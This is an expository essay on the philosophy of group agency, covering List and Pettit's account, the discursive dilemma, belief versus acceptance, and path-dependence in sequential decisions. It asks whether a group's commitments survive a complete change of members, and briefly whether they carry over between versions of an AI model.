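# How group agents keep their beliefs and commitments when their members change, and whether model lineages do the same

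## Group agents, their attitudes, and what it means for these to survive a change of members

A group agent is an organised group that forms judgments and goals of its own and acts on them through its members. The usual examples are companies, courts, political parties, trade unions, churches, universities and states. People ascribe beliefs, intentions and promises to such groups about as readily as to one another. They say that a party believes taxes are too high, or that a bank promises to repay its bondholders. Many of these groups outlive everyone who belongs to them at a given time. A court may stand by a ruling made by judges who all died a century ago, and a company still owes money that no present director borrowed. Philosophers disagree about what makes it true that a group believes or has promised something. A complete change of members sharpens the disagreement, because the people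 whose minds might have explained the belief or promise are gone.

### What makes a group an agent

The most widely used definition comes from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, whose 2011 book *Group Agency* starts from agency in general and then argues that groups can have it. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) reports that they set three conditions for agency, each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must have beliefs about how things are (representational states), desires or preferences (motivational states), and the capacity to process both and act on them.

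These conditions don't require a brain or consciousness, so quite simple systems meet them. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) describes a robot that scans a table top for bottles and glasses lying on their sides and sets them upright, adjusting its movements to the size, shape and distance of each. A sunflower that follows the sun does not meet the conditions, because it adjusts only to the angle of the light.

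Most collections of people do not pass either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* takes a case from John Searle in which people scattered about a park all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They are not acting together, as dancers would be if they made exactly the same movements in a performance. But even acting together is not enough for group agency. In Pettit's example, strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child. We can only guess how these people would have planned the rescue with a life raft to hand, or from a crumbling cliff, because nothing about the group settles the question. A company or a church has procedures for making plans in new situations, so the same question about it has an answer, though a partly indeterminate one.

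Pettit borrows a term from decision theory and says that a group agent has a kinematics: a basis on which it updates its attitudes as circumstances vary, "robustly over changes in or of its personnel". Persistence through a change of members is therefore part of his definition. The requirement concerns the group's dispositions, so a club that dissolves after a week can meet it if it would have gone on updating in the same way with different members. The requirement also applies only to the basis for updating, so the group's particular beliefs can change. If a party reverses its view on tariffs after an influx of new delegates, by a vote its rules allow, it still has the same kinematics.

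The members supply all of this by acquiescence, which means that founders and latecomers alike go along with what the organisation asks of them and accept that others will play their parts. Pettit holds that they must do so intentionally, at least in the weak sense of foreseeing that their actions help the group to perform, but need not do so voluntarily. A worker who signs up because the alternative is starvation is still a member. Members also need not care about the group's aims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student who does rocket research on money that the United States provides in order to win the space race, but who is thinking about a career and a mortgage. A newcomer can therefore help to carry out a purpose that he or she did not choose and does not share.

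On Pettit's account, the members acquiesce in a voice that speaks for the group, which may be one person's or the output of a procedure. When the voice declares that the group intends something, it creates that intention rather than reporting one the group already had, provided the members are ready to act accordingly. The group can't simply take a majority vote on every question, because majorities on connected questions can contradict each other even when each voter is consistent (the discursive dilemma). It therefore has to build some check for consistency into its voice.

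### Three questions about persistence

The claim that a group's attitude has survived a change of members can mean several things. The *ascription question* is whether the group still has the attitude, for example whether a company still intends to close a plant. The *guidance question* is whether the attitude still shapes what the group decides. The *held-to question* is whether anyone, inside or outside the group, can still hold the group to the attitude and complain if the group departs from it.

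A small example shows how the answers differ. A rowing club promises to lend a neighbouring club £5,000 the following spring for a new boathouse roof. The committee votes, and the secretary records the decision in the minutes and writes to the neighbouring club. By spring, every officer and everyone else who voted has left.

Suppose first that the new committee never opens the minute book and spends the money on oars. The promise no longer affects what the club does, but the neighbours have their letter and can hold the club to it. It is less clear whether the club still *intends* to make the loan. It does if we judge by the record, since the club adopted the plan and never withdrew it, but not if we judge by behaviour, since nothing in the way the club now works would lead to a payment. Pettit's account gives some support to both answers, because the authorised voice has spoken but the present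 members do not know what it said and can hardly be following it.

Or suppose that the new committee reads the minutes and votes to cancel. The club no longer intends to lend, and its budget no longer allows for a loan, but the neighbours can still hold it to its promise. The intention can also outlast the obligation. If the neighbours find another lender and write to release the club, but the letter gets lost, the treasurer will keep £5,000 set aside for months. The club still intends to lend, and this still guides its spending, though nobody could now complain if it dropped the plan.

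Pettit makes the held-to question more exact by asking which excuses a speaker has given up. Someone who only reports an intention and then fails to act on it can say that he misread his own mind, or that he has since changed it. In Pettit's terms, a speaker who *avows* an attitude gives up the first excuse, and one who *pledges* it gives up both. A group's statements about itself always count as avowals, because the voice that makes them also makes the attitudes the group's, and so cannot have been misled by evidence about what those attitudes were. A group can also pledge its intentions, but not its beliefs or desires. Beliefs have to follow data outside the group's control, and desires depend on whether the thing desired has the features that made it attractive, so the group cannot promise to keep either. The rowing club's new committee may therefore announce that the club no longer believes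 its roof is sound, but it may not excuse itself to the neighbours by saying that the club has changed its mind about the loan.

Neither list of excuses includes the departure of the people who gave the pledge. If the pledge was the group's, it is hard to see how their departure could excuse breaking it. This does not yet give the new treasurer a duty to pay. Pettit uses "commitment" as game theorists do, to mean staking something on one's words so that others will believe them. He separates this from the normative sense, in which one ought to do what one is committed to. His account explains why a club would want its word to outlast its officers, since it wants lenders and neighbours to rely on it. Whether the officers who inherit that word have reason to honour it is a separate question.

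### Belief and acceptance

Some philosophers doubt that group agents' attitudes are beliefs at all. This doubt goes back to L. Jonathan Cohen, whose definitions Gilbert and Pilchman set out in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. For Cohen, to believe something is to be disposed to feel that it is true when one considers it. To accept something is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise for reasoning and acting in a given setting, which a person can do without feeling that it is true. A barrister can accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent without believing it. Cohen concluded that organisations accept premises and pursue goals but do not have beliefs, because they have no feelings.

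The argument depends on its first premise, which has won little support. Raimo Tuomela objected that Cohen's feelings of truth are just the thought that the content is true. Leslie Stevenson gave the example of a widow who feels that her husband is in the house while knowing that he is dead. Gilbert and Pilchman add that Cohen drew his definition from individual human beings, so it may not fit groups, which need to be studied separately.

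Wray (2001), in *Collective belief and acceptance*, reached a conclusion like Cohen's for a different reason. He argued that groups adopt their views as means to their goals, whereas proper beliefs are not adopted in that way. If we call these views beliefs, he said, groups will look irrational, because they will seem to change their beliefs for irrelevant reasons. Margaret Gilbert, whose account of collective belief Wray had criticized, replied in *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002). In her view, a group believes something when its members are jointly committed to believe it as a body, and she argued, partly on methodological grounds, that this is a kind of belief.

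An example on the Oxford University Press blog (2014) challenges any account on which a group believes what its members jointly accept. The directors of a tobacco company all believe that smoking is addictive and harmful. Because of the money at stake, they openly agree that the company's official position is the opposite, and the company prints this in its advertising. We would ordinarily say that the company is lying, but on the joint acceptance account it is stating what it believes.

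Suppose the company's whole board retires, and the new directors, who have seen only the published position, believe it. The company still makes the same claim in its advertisements and still has a policy of defending it, but what began as a lie now looks much more like a belief. New officers can easily take over their predecessors' acceptance of a premise, since they only have to keep using it, but they may not inherit the conviction or the evidence behind it at all. "Attitude" and "judgment" can refer to either belief or acceptance, so they are safer words where an argument does not depend on the difference.

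### Group minds, or shorthand for members

An older dispute underlies this, about whether the attitudes can belong to anything except people. Anthony Quinton held in the 1970s that talk of what groups believe is a metaphorical, indirect way of talking about their members. On his view, to say that the industrial working class is determined to resist a law is to say that all or most industrial workers are. Gilbert and Pilchman call this the summative account and give its simplest form: a group believes that *p* if and only if all or most of its members believe that *p*.

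They give an everyday counterexample to the simple summative account, on which a group believes whatever most of its members believe. Joe tells Karen it is a lovely day to be pleasant, and she says yes to be agreeable. When Fred comes by and complains about the weather, Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!" She seems to be right about what they think as a pair, whatever either of them privately thinks. The account also has trouble with changes of membership. If it were true, enough converts with other opinions would change a church's doctrine on the day they joined, without a council or a vote and regardless of its written creed.

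Kirk Ludwig's reduction avoids this trouble. In *The Ontology of Collective Action*, he asks whether sentences about what groups do can be true only if there are group agents over and above individual ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reads "we painted the house" as a statement about the members, meaning that one event had more than one agent. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* he extends this treatment to institutions, which he regards as systems of roles. People collectively accept what each role is for, and whoever occupies it fulfils that function partly through their own intentional acts. On this view, what the United States Supreme Court did in 1954, for example, is what its justices did that year. Over a period in which every occupant changes, the institution's agency is still only the sum of what individuals contributed at different times.

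Realists about group minds reply that this leaves something unexplained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit argues that a group has all the functional marks of a mind if it forms views in line with its evidence and acts in line with its goals. And where a procedure lets the group's past judgments constrain its next one, the group may reach a conclusion that none of its members personally holds, and that no summary of their opinions could yield. Critics answer that the members may each intend to keep the group consistent, in which case their intentions explain its rationality. But when membership changes, this explanation requires each newcomer to acquire the intention and learn which judgments to be consistent with. Realists must also account for newcomers, because a group mind that depends on its members' acquiescence needs theirs too.

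The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. List, in *Group agency and social ontology*, says that good social science often has to ascribe attitudes to groups, and also that group agency has individualistic foundations. Himmelreich, in *Existence, Really?*, argues that some of the disputants hold rival views of what it means for anything to exist, without sufficiently acknowledging it. Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, would rather we stopped ascribing beliefs to groups altogether, because such ascriptions have so many meanings that hearers often cannot tell which one a speaker intends, and may be misled even by a true statement from an honest speaker. This dispute hardly affects the guidance and held-to questions. Quinton's followers and Pettit's can investigate in the same way whether the minute book affects what the treasurer does, and whether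 the neighbours may demand their £5,000. They will still disagree about the ascription question and about who exactly owes the money.

### Model versions and model lineages

The comparison with AI needs two more terms. A large language model is a program that produces text by passing its input through a very large set of numbers, called weights, set during training. A *model version* is one trained release of such a model, with its own fixed weights. Conversations with users do not change these weights. If a version appears to remember last week's conversation, another part of the product has stored text and fed it back in. After some months, the developer usually releases another version with different weights under the same family name. A *model lineage* is a series of versions that one developer releases as successors of each other, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude models.

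A model lineage resembles a club with changing officers in that the name and the developer stay, often along with a written statement of how the models should behave, while the model that produces the answers changes. It differs from most clubs in that a single version runs as many copies at once, and an old version may stay in service beside its successor. It is also unclear whether a version corresponds to an officer, who leaves while the club goes on, or to the entire club at one stage of its history. If one version gives users an assurance that it will never flatter them, the three questions can be asked about the next version: whether the assurance is still in any sense the lineage's, whether it affects what the new version writes, and whether a flattered user has anyone to complain to.

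## Letting past judgments settle new ones

List and Pettit's account of how a group can hold views of its own, and keep them, starts from a problem about voting. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, illustrates it with three judges hearing a tort case, in which an injured person (the plaintiff) seeks compensation. By law the defendant is liable if and only if his negligence caused the injury and he had a duty of care towards the plaintiff. The judges vote as follows:

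| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did his negligence cause the injury? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did he have a duty of care? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | Yes | No |

Each judge has applied the law correctly to his or her own findings. But by two votes to one they find that the defendant caused the harm, that he had a duty of care, and that he is not liable, which contradicts the law they all accept. If the court follows a conclusion-based procedure, it counts only the votes on liability and finds the defendant not liable. If it follows a premise-based procedure, it votes on causation and duty, derives liability from the results, and finds him liable. The judges' opinions are the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the procedure.

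The legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager identified this problem in courts. Pettit calls it the discursive dilemma, because it can arise in any group that decides by giving reasons. In one of his examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the protection is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet every condition passes two to one. Under the premise-based procedure, the chair can announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise while no member intends it.

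Other voting rules don't remove the problem. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure for deciding logically connected questions can meet four conditions at once. *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen 2021) quotes the conditions from their book. The procedure must work for any combination of consistent opinions among the members (universal domain), give the group consistent judgments on all the questions (collective rationality), and weigh all members' opinions equally (anonymity). The group's judgment on each question must also depend only on the members' judgments on that question, in the same way for every question (systematicity).

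A group could avoid inconsistency by requiring more than a simple majority. With three questions, any majority above two-thirds guarantees consistency, but a court of three would then need unanimity, and the judges in the tort case are not unanimous on any question. List and Pettit prefer to give up systematicity. The premise-based procedure does this by deriving the verdict on liability from votes on the premises rather than from a vote on liability itself.

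### Why the record has to count

Many groups never vote on reasons. Their members support the same policy on different grounds, and nobody asks them to agree on the grounds. Pettit replies that such a group still accumulates decisions, and sooner or later some of them will imply an answer to a new question. The premises are then the group's own past judgments, which it may have made months or years apart. He argues in nine steps that a group with a purpose can't ignore them:

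1. People who pursue a purpose together have to endorse judgments about how to act, for example about which means are best.
2. They usually have to discuss these judgments explicitly, so the group builds up a record.
3. In some new cases, only one answer will be consistent with the record.
4. The group will therefore face discursive dilemmas over time, and have to choose between following its members' views and being consistent.
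5. If it tolerates inconsistency it will not be effective or credible, because actions based on conflicting judgments cannot all advance the same purpose.
6. It needs to be effective and to appear so, or it will lose its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders.
7. It is therefore bound to try to collectivize reason, which means making its judgments as a group meet the demands of consistency.
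8. If it always restored consistency by dropping a past commitment, nobody could take it seriously.
9. It must therefore let its past commitments guide its new judgments much of the time.

The first seven steps give older judgments no advantage over newer ones. A group that cancelled an old decision whenever it clashed with a new one would still be consistent at every moment. Only steps 8 and 9 favour older judgments, and Pettit presents them as plausible additions that his main argument does not need. They are needed to explain how commitments outlast members, but they are fairly weak. They require a group to keep many of its commitments, but not any particular one. They also rest mainly on the group's concern for its reputation, which matters less when nobody is watching, although even an unobserved group has to keep some plans stable to finish a long project.

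### A party that changes its members

Pettit illustrates the argument with a political party that decides by majority vote. In March it announces that it will not raise taxes, and in June that it will increase defence spending. In September it has to decide whether to increase other spending too. The example assumes that the party will not borrow, so it can't spend more on everything without raising taxes. Its three members have these views:

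| Question | Member A | Member B | Member C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Spend more on defence? | Yes | No, spend less | Yes | Yes |
| Spend more on other things? | No, spend less | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable budget. A would pay for defence by cutting other spending, B would do the reverse, and C would raise taxes and spend more on both. But if the party votes again in September, B and C will outvote A, and the party will have promised to spend more on both without raising taxes. Pettit says this would make it a laughing-stock. The party may occasionally cancel an earlier decision, but normally it has to let the March and June votes settle the matter and refuse the extra spending, although B and C want it.

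The party has to overrule two of its three members whichever decision it gives up. A and B oppose a tax rise, A and C want to spend more on defence, and B and C want to spend more elsewhere.

In Pettit's case, the members stay the same throughout. Suppose instead that A, B and C all leave in August, and that their replacements, D, E and F, all think as C does. In September they vote unanimously for more spending. Their vote still conflicts with the record, but they all agree with one another. If they cancel the tax pledge, the party will be consistent without overruling any current member. Consistency therefore gives them no reason to prefer keeping the pledge to cancelling it, and only steps 8 and 9 favour keeping it.

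If D, E and F keep the tax pledge, they give up more than the judges did. Judges A and B lost on liability, but the ruling followed from what most of the court thought about causation and duty. D, E and F would be refusing spending that they all want because of a pledge that they all reject. If the newcomers instead have the same mixture of views as A, B and C, the party is back in its original difficulty.

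Steps 8 and 9 still apply after the change, since voters heard the pledge from the party and can hold a reversal against it. But a reversal probably does less damage to the party's reputation when the leadership is entirely new. D, E and F can say openly that they are abandoning their predecessors' tax policy, and they will look less fickle than A, B and C would have if they had reversed themselves within six months. Concern for the party's reputation is therefore weakest when it is the only reason left to keep the pledge. It still matters, because a party that dropped its policies at every change of leadership could not make credible promises that extend past the next change.

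The newcomers also have to find out what the party decided, which A, B and C could remember. Knowing it may not be enough, because Pettit argues that the members of a group have to think of its past words as what "we" maintain. Otherwise, they could work out what follows from the group's commitments, as any journalist could, without drawing the conclusion themselves. A, B and C took part in the decisions and would hardly notice that they were thinking this way, but D, E and F have to treat as their own a pledge that none of them voted for.

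### Checking a provisional vote

A party could adopt an automatic rule that earlier decisions always win, like the one in List's formal model of sequential decisions. Pettit thinks such rules are too rigid. In a passage quoted in Townsend's *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (2013), he argues that when a person realises that some of his beliefs imply another, it may be more rational to give up one of the old beliefs than to accept the new one.

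Pettit favours a straw-vote procedure instead. The members take a provisional vote on the new question and check the result against their earlier judgments. If the two conflict, they consider every change to the old or new judgments that would restore consistency, and vote on which to make. Pettit regards this as reasoning, which is more than being rational, because the group examines its own judgments and corrects them. The robot that sets bottles upright is rational, within its limits, only because of how its makers built it.

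In Pettit's own example of the party, the procedure would split the vote three ways. To restore consistency, A would refuse the other spending, B would cut defence and C would raise taxes, because each of these changes produces that member's preferred budget. Voting on the options in pairs may not help, because majorities can prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*, as Flanagan (2017) points out in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?* The party would need a further rule, such as giving the chair a casting vote or breaking ties in favour of its earlier decisions. The second of these would give the same result here as the automatic rule.

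D, E and F would have no such difficulty and would all vote to raise taxes, ending the pledge. A straw vote makes newcomers confront the record but does not protect anything in it. If they keep using the procedure, the practice of checking new votes against old ones survives the change of members. That practice meets Pettit's requirement that a group have a stable basis for updating its attitudes, but it does not preserve the attitudes themselves.

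### Dependence on the members as a whole

List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes only when we take these as a whole. The judges' votes on liability are not enough to tell us whether the court in the tort case holds the defendant liable; we also need their votes on causation and duty, and the procedure that combines them. Pettit adds that this is not mysterious, because if we copied everything about the members and the relations between them, including their judgments and their readiness to accept a procedure, we would also copy all the group's judgments. Philosophers call this kind of dependence supervenience.

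A change of members complicates the claim. Suppose the present members of two parties have the same opinions about taxes and spending and are equally ready to follow past decisions, but their predecessors voted against a tax rise in one party and for it in the other. In September, the record rules out more spending in the first party and permits it in the second. Supervenience still holds if the present members have read their party's minutes, since they then have different beliefs about what their parties have decided.

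But suppose nobody in either party has yet opened the minute book. Then the present members don't differ in any way that could make the parties' attitudes differ. A defender of Pettit could reply that a group's attitudes also depend on its former members, or that a decision no present member knows about is no longer the party's view. The rowing club with the unread minutes raised the same difficulty, and Pettit's example avoids it because A, B and C never leave.

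The impossibility theorem also does not settle this case, because it concerns a single set of members whose opinions the group combines all at once. A party bound by its record would satisfy anonymity in September because it would ignore D, E and F equally.

### What the critics dispute

Most of the critics have attacked the claim that group attitudes are irreducible, meaning that we cannot explain them away as attitudes of the members. List and Pettit infer this from the fact that a group must often believe what few of its members personally believe. Kurt Sylvan argues in *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) that the inference is invalid, because the group's belief may still depend directly on weaker attitudes that its members have to the same proposition. In the tort case, judges A and B do not believe that the defendant is liable, but once the court has followed the premise-based procedure,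 they may accept this conclusion as the court's view, in something like Cohen's sense of acceptance. The court's judgment would then correspond to an attitude that all three judges have.

The workers' case is harder to explain in this way, because nobody has had time to accept the decision when the chair announces it. But the workers have accepted in advance whatever the procedure produces, and a reductionist could say that this is enough. Either way, Sylvan's objection is compatible with persistence. It suggests that an old judgment lasts because each new group of members comes to accept it, and a believer in irreducible group minds could agree that this is how the judgment survives in practice.

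According to Flanagan, List and Pettit's argument needs an unstated assumption that we can identify a group's intention even when no rule, such as majority voting, determines it from the members' attitudes. He thinks this is false. A person can tell us what she intends without our knowing how she came to intend it, but a group has no such direct access to its own mind. We find out what a court has decided by applying the rule that turns its judges' votes into decisions. Flanagan concludes that if the rule yields contradictory attitudes, then the group has contradictory attitudes, and group agency is not wholly rational. He notes that when majorities on a court conflict, the judges do not take a further vote on which majority judgment to revise. The dispute has prompted at least one empirical test, *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency*, which examines which of the US Supreme Court's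 reasons carry weight in later cases.

List and Pettit could argue that the straw vote procedure is more than a rule of this kind. Flanagan answers that in their own example, the straw vote is a rule under which the majority's view about what to revise determines the group's attitude.

Flanagan's objection affects persistence. If a party can oppose higher taxes while approving spending that requires them, its decision in March may last for years without settling what it decides in September. Some parties will have a rule that lets past decisions settle new questions, but on his view a group agent need not have one. Pettit can answer with step 5, since no government could carry out the contradictory budget. That shows that the party would fail at its purpose, but not that it lacks the contradictory attitudes, so the answer works better as advice to groups than as an account of what they are.

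Moen objects that members will not vote sincerely. In his example, a committee of three must give a junior academic tenure if and only if the candidate is both a good researcher and a good teacher. A thinks the candidate is both, B thinks only the research is good, and C thinks only the teaching is. Under a premise-based procedure, sincere votes lead to tenure, which B and C oppose. If they care most about the result, B will vote against the research and C against the teaching, and the candidate will fail on both counts. Under a conclusion-based procedure, B and C can block tenure by voting sincerely.

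If B and C care more about the committee's findings than about the result, the candidate gets tenure under either procedure. When the votes on the premises decide tenure, B and C vote sincerely. When a direct vote decides it, they vote for tenure so that the committee will not have to reject a finding they agree with. Moen shows that the outcome depends on what the members care about and not on the procedure, and concludes that the group does not control its own attitudes.

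Franz Dietrich and List proved that, for connected questions, any procedure that always gives consistent judgments and responds to the members' votes is open to such manipulation, unless one member dictates the result. List and Pettit suggest encouraging a culture in which members disapprove of insincere voting. Moen doubts that this will work where most members gain from voting insincerely, as B and C do.

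This is a serious objection to irreducibility when, as Moen assumes, members know how the others will vote and care more about some questions than others. When a group decides connected questions months apart, its members often know much less. In March, B may not know that other spending will come up in September, or who will vote on it. Once the party has adopted the tax pledge, D, E and F cannot get rid of it by misreporting their opinions about taxes, unless the party votes on the question again. A long record therefore gives members fewer opportunities to vote strategically.

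But relying on past judgments can also preserve the results of strategic votes. In another of Moen's examples, all three members of a party believe that greenhouse gas emissions cause global warming, but two of them vote against the proposition in order to block a climate policy. The party is now on record as denying something that all its members believe. Newcomers who know only the record may take the denial for their predecessors' honest opinion and derive further policies from it.

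Townsend asks who is supposed to collectivize reason. He begins with three television viewers who answer a survey. Most want Olympic diving to replace one of two programmes, but most oppose dropping the first and most oppose dropping the second. Nobody would call the viewers irrational, because they share no purpose. The judges do share one, and Townsend grants that this gives each of them a reason to avoid contradictory rulings, even if the court is not yet an agent.

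He sees a difficulty in the next step, when people examine and correct the group's judgments. He argues that they do this as parts of the group's machinery and not as agents in their own right, so they cannot jointly intend to do it, and only a group agent that already exists could. This inference seems hasty. The members of a trade union can intend that the union decide on a strike by ballot and that they all abide by the result, although each knows he may be outvoted.

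Even if Townsend is right, his puzzle is about how group agents begin. He allows that an established group can sustain itself by the same procedures. Newcomers who join an established party one at a time can learn its procedures from existing members. The puzzle may return if A, B and C all leave before anyone replaces them. D, E and F then take over a name and a minute book, and they have to regard themselves as the party before its record can settle anything for them. Townsend tentatively suggests that a group's standing as an agent depends partly on recognition by others. If so, voters who keep quoting the March pledge to D, E and F are helping to make them the same party.

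## When the order of decisions fixes the outcome

Pettit thought it too rigid to let earlier decisions win automatically. The automatic rule is still worth studying because it gives a group's record more power over new questions than his straw vote does, and because its effects can be worked out exactly. List (2002) worked them out for groups that decide connected questions one at a time. His paper, *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, appeared in the *American Political Science Review* in 2004 and is mainly about path-dependence, where a group would have reached a different result if it had taken the same questions in a different order.

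### List's model

The *agenda* is a finite set of propositions that the group has to decide. It includes the negation of every proposition in it and leaves out anything that logic alone makes true or false. The group's *initial disposition* on a proposition is the verdict it would give if it considered that proposition in isolation. In a club that votes, this can be the majority's opinion. List points out that one can speak of a group's dispositions without taking a position on whether groups have minds. A disposition not to accept a proposition is weaker than a disposition to accept its negation, since a group may not be disposed to accept either.

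The *decision path* is the order in which the group considers the propositions, each once. It usually represents the order in time, but it can also represent logical priority, with premises before conclusions.

The *priority-to-the-past rule* determines what happens at each step. Let S be the set of propositions the group has accepted so far, which is empty at the start, and let X be the proposition it is now considering.

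- **Case 1:** S implies X, or S implies not-X. The group accepts whichever of the two S implies, regardless of its disposition.
- **Case 2:** S implies neither. The group follows its disposition, so it adds X to S if it is disposed to accept X, and otherwise leaves S unchanged.

A group that follows the rule can never contradict itself, because it never accepts anything that conflicts with what it has already accepted. But the model assumes that the group notices every implication of its past decisions, which a real committee with a long record may not. The model also treats acceptance as all or nothing, which List thinks suits questions about what ought to be done better than questions of fact, where people have degrees of belief.

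### Three members and three outcomes

Suppose the rowing club has a committee of three, who disagree about racing and about whether to hire a coach:

| Proposition | A | B | C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: the club should put racing first | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| P→Q: if the club should put racing first, it should hire a coach | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Q: the club should hire a coach | Yes | No | No | No |

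All three members' views are consistent. B wants a racing club without a coach, and C thinks a racing club would need one but would rather row for pleasure. The majority views are jointly inconsistent, as in any discursive dilemma. For simplicity, suppose that a member who votes no on a proposition accepts its negation, and that the club decides each proposition and its negation together.

If the committee starts with P, its record is empty, so Case 2 applies and it accepts P by two votes to one. P alone implies nothing about P→Q, so Case 2 applies again and the committee accepts P→Q, also by two to one. The record now implies Q, so Case 1 applies and the club accepts that it should hire a coach, although B and C are against it.

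If the committee starts with the coach instead, it accepts not-Q by two to one. It then accepts P, and these two judgments together imply that P→Q is false, so the club has to reject a conditional that A and C both believe. The six possible orders produce three outcomes:

| Order of decisions | What the club accepts | Where it overrules the majority |
|---|---|---|
| P, P→Q, Q *or* P→Q, P, Q | P, P→Q, Q | Q |
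| Q, P, P→Q *or* P, Q, P→Q | P, not-(P→Q), not-Q | P→Q |
| Q, P→Q, P *or* P→Q, Q, P | not-P, P→Q, not-Q | P |

The club always follows the majority on the first two questions and overrules it on the last. Its opinions end up exactly matching A's in the top row, B's in the middle row and C's in the bottom row. Whoever decides which question comes last therefore decides whose opinions the club adopts.

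### Replacing the committee between votes

List assumes that the dispositions stay fixed throughout, so his theorems do not cover a change of members. But each step of the rule uses only the record and the current dispositions, so we can extend the model by letting different people supply the dispositions at different steps.

Suppose the committee accepts P and P→Q in the spring, and then A, B and C leave. Their three replacements row for pleasure and reject both P and Q. They accept P→Q, because in propositional logic a conditional counts as true when its first part is false, so they hold the same views as C. In the autumn they consider whether to hire a coach. The recorded commitments to P and P→Q imply that they should, so Case 1 applies, and the club accepts Q even though every committee member rejects it.

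This does not require replacing every member. Only A wanted a coach, so if someone who thinks like C replaces A, nobody on the committee supports Q.

A group can also overrule all its members when its membership hasn't changed. List adapts an example of Pettit's in which a government of three ministers considers spending more on education, health and defence. One minister wants to spend more on education and health, one on education and defence, and one on health and defence. They all oppose a tax rise, but agree that making all three increases would require one. If they vote on spending first, each increase passes by two to one, and the government then has to accept a tax rise that every minister opposes.

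Each minister, however, voted for two of the increases and so helped to make the tax rise necessary, whereas the new rowing committee did not vote for anything. The club also could not have reached its position if its committee had stayed the same. Any two majorities of the same committee share at least one member, and a consistent member who accepts both P and P→Q also accepts Q. So if the committee that voted for P and P→Q were still in office, at least one of its members would want the coach.

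The newcomers also cannot repeal P, the one inherited judgment they reject, unless they give up the rule. On a decision path, the group considers each proposition only once, and it has already decided P.

List does not recommend the rule for every group. He thinks it is most plausible where earlier propositions are logically prior to later ones, where the law requires a group to follow its past decisions (as with precedent), or where a reversal would damage the group's credibility or be too expensive. Logical priority gives the newcomers a reason to settle the club's purpose before deciding about a coach, but not to keep an answer about the purpose that none of them believes. The expense of a reversal is a better reason to keep the old answer, because it need not fall when the members change. If the club has already ordered racing boats, returning them costs the same whoever is on the committee.

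### When the order matters

List distinguishes two degrees of path-dependence. Path-dependence is *strong* when one order leads a group to accept a proposition and another leads it to accept its negation, as with the coach. It is *weak* when two orders lead to different results, whether or not the results contradict each other.

His first main result is that strong path-dependence occurs if and only if the group's dispositions are inconsistent, meaning that the propositions it is disposed to accept cannot all be true. The proof relies on the fact that if the dispositions are inconsistent, some of them together imply a proposition while others imply its negation. The club's dispositions to accept P and P→Q imply Q, but it is also disposed to accept not-Q. It will accept Q if it considers P and P→Q first, and not-Q if it considers the coach first. If the dispositions are consistent, there is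 no such conflict, so changing the order cannot switch the group from a proposition to its negation.

Consistent dispositions can still allow weak path-dependence if they are not deductively closed, meaning that the group is disposed to accept certain propositions but not something that follows from them. Suppose a nine-member committee accepts a proposition only if at least seven members support it. Five members accept P, P→Q and Q, two accept only P, and two accept only P→Q. P and P→Q then have seven supporters each, but Q has five and not-Q has four. If the committee begins with P and P→Q, it accepts Q as a consequence. If it begins with Q, it accepts neither Q nor not-Q, then accepts P and P→Q and never returns to Q.

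The order of decisions can also affect an individual's conclusions. List imagines someone who thinks that young people should be free to plan their own lives and that, if so, compulsory national service is unjustified. The same person thinks that national service reduces crime and that, if so, it is justified. He will reach opposite conclusions depending on which pair he considers first.

Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, use the model to explain framing effects, in which people choose differently when the same options are described in different words. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a hypothetical disease threatening 600 people. Among those who read about the options in terms of lives saved, 72 per cent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were described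 to others in terms of deaths, 78 per cent preferred the gamble. Gold and List suggest that the first description brings to mind a principle against risking that nobody is saved, while the second brings to mind a principle against condemning people to certain death. Someone who accepts both principles will apply whichever comes to mind first.

An individual can avoid path-dependence by making his opinions consistent and accepting what follows from them. List's second main result is that a group can't generally do this, even if all its members do. Suppose a group forms its disposition on each proposition from the members' votes on that proposition, using the same voting rule throughout. If members may hold any consistent combination of opinions, every member counts equally, and the group must reach a verdict on everything, no such rule can guarantee that the order of decisions will never matter.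 This follows from List and Pettit's earlier impossibility theorem. The order doesn't matter in every case, though. If the members agree about everything, for example, any order gives the same result.

That last exception no longer holds when members change. Suppose everyone on the old committee accepts P, P→Q and Q, while everyone on the new one accepts P→Q but rejects P and Q. Either committee alone would reach the same conclusions in any order. But if the old committee settles P and P→Q before it leaves, the club will accept that it should hire a coach. If it settles only P→Q, the new committee will be free to decide against hiring one. The old committee's acceptance of P and P→Q is inconsistent with the new committee's rejection of Q, and List's model treats this combination the same way as inconsistent dispositions in a single group.

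### Using the order to win

List's third main result is that path-dependence allows two kinds of manipulation. The more obvious kind is agenda setting. In the government example, a minister who cares most about defence will want to vote on spending before taxes. One who wants to prevent an increase in defence spending will put taxes first. The government will then reject a tax rise, approve more money for education and health, and have to refuse an increase for defence.

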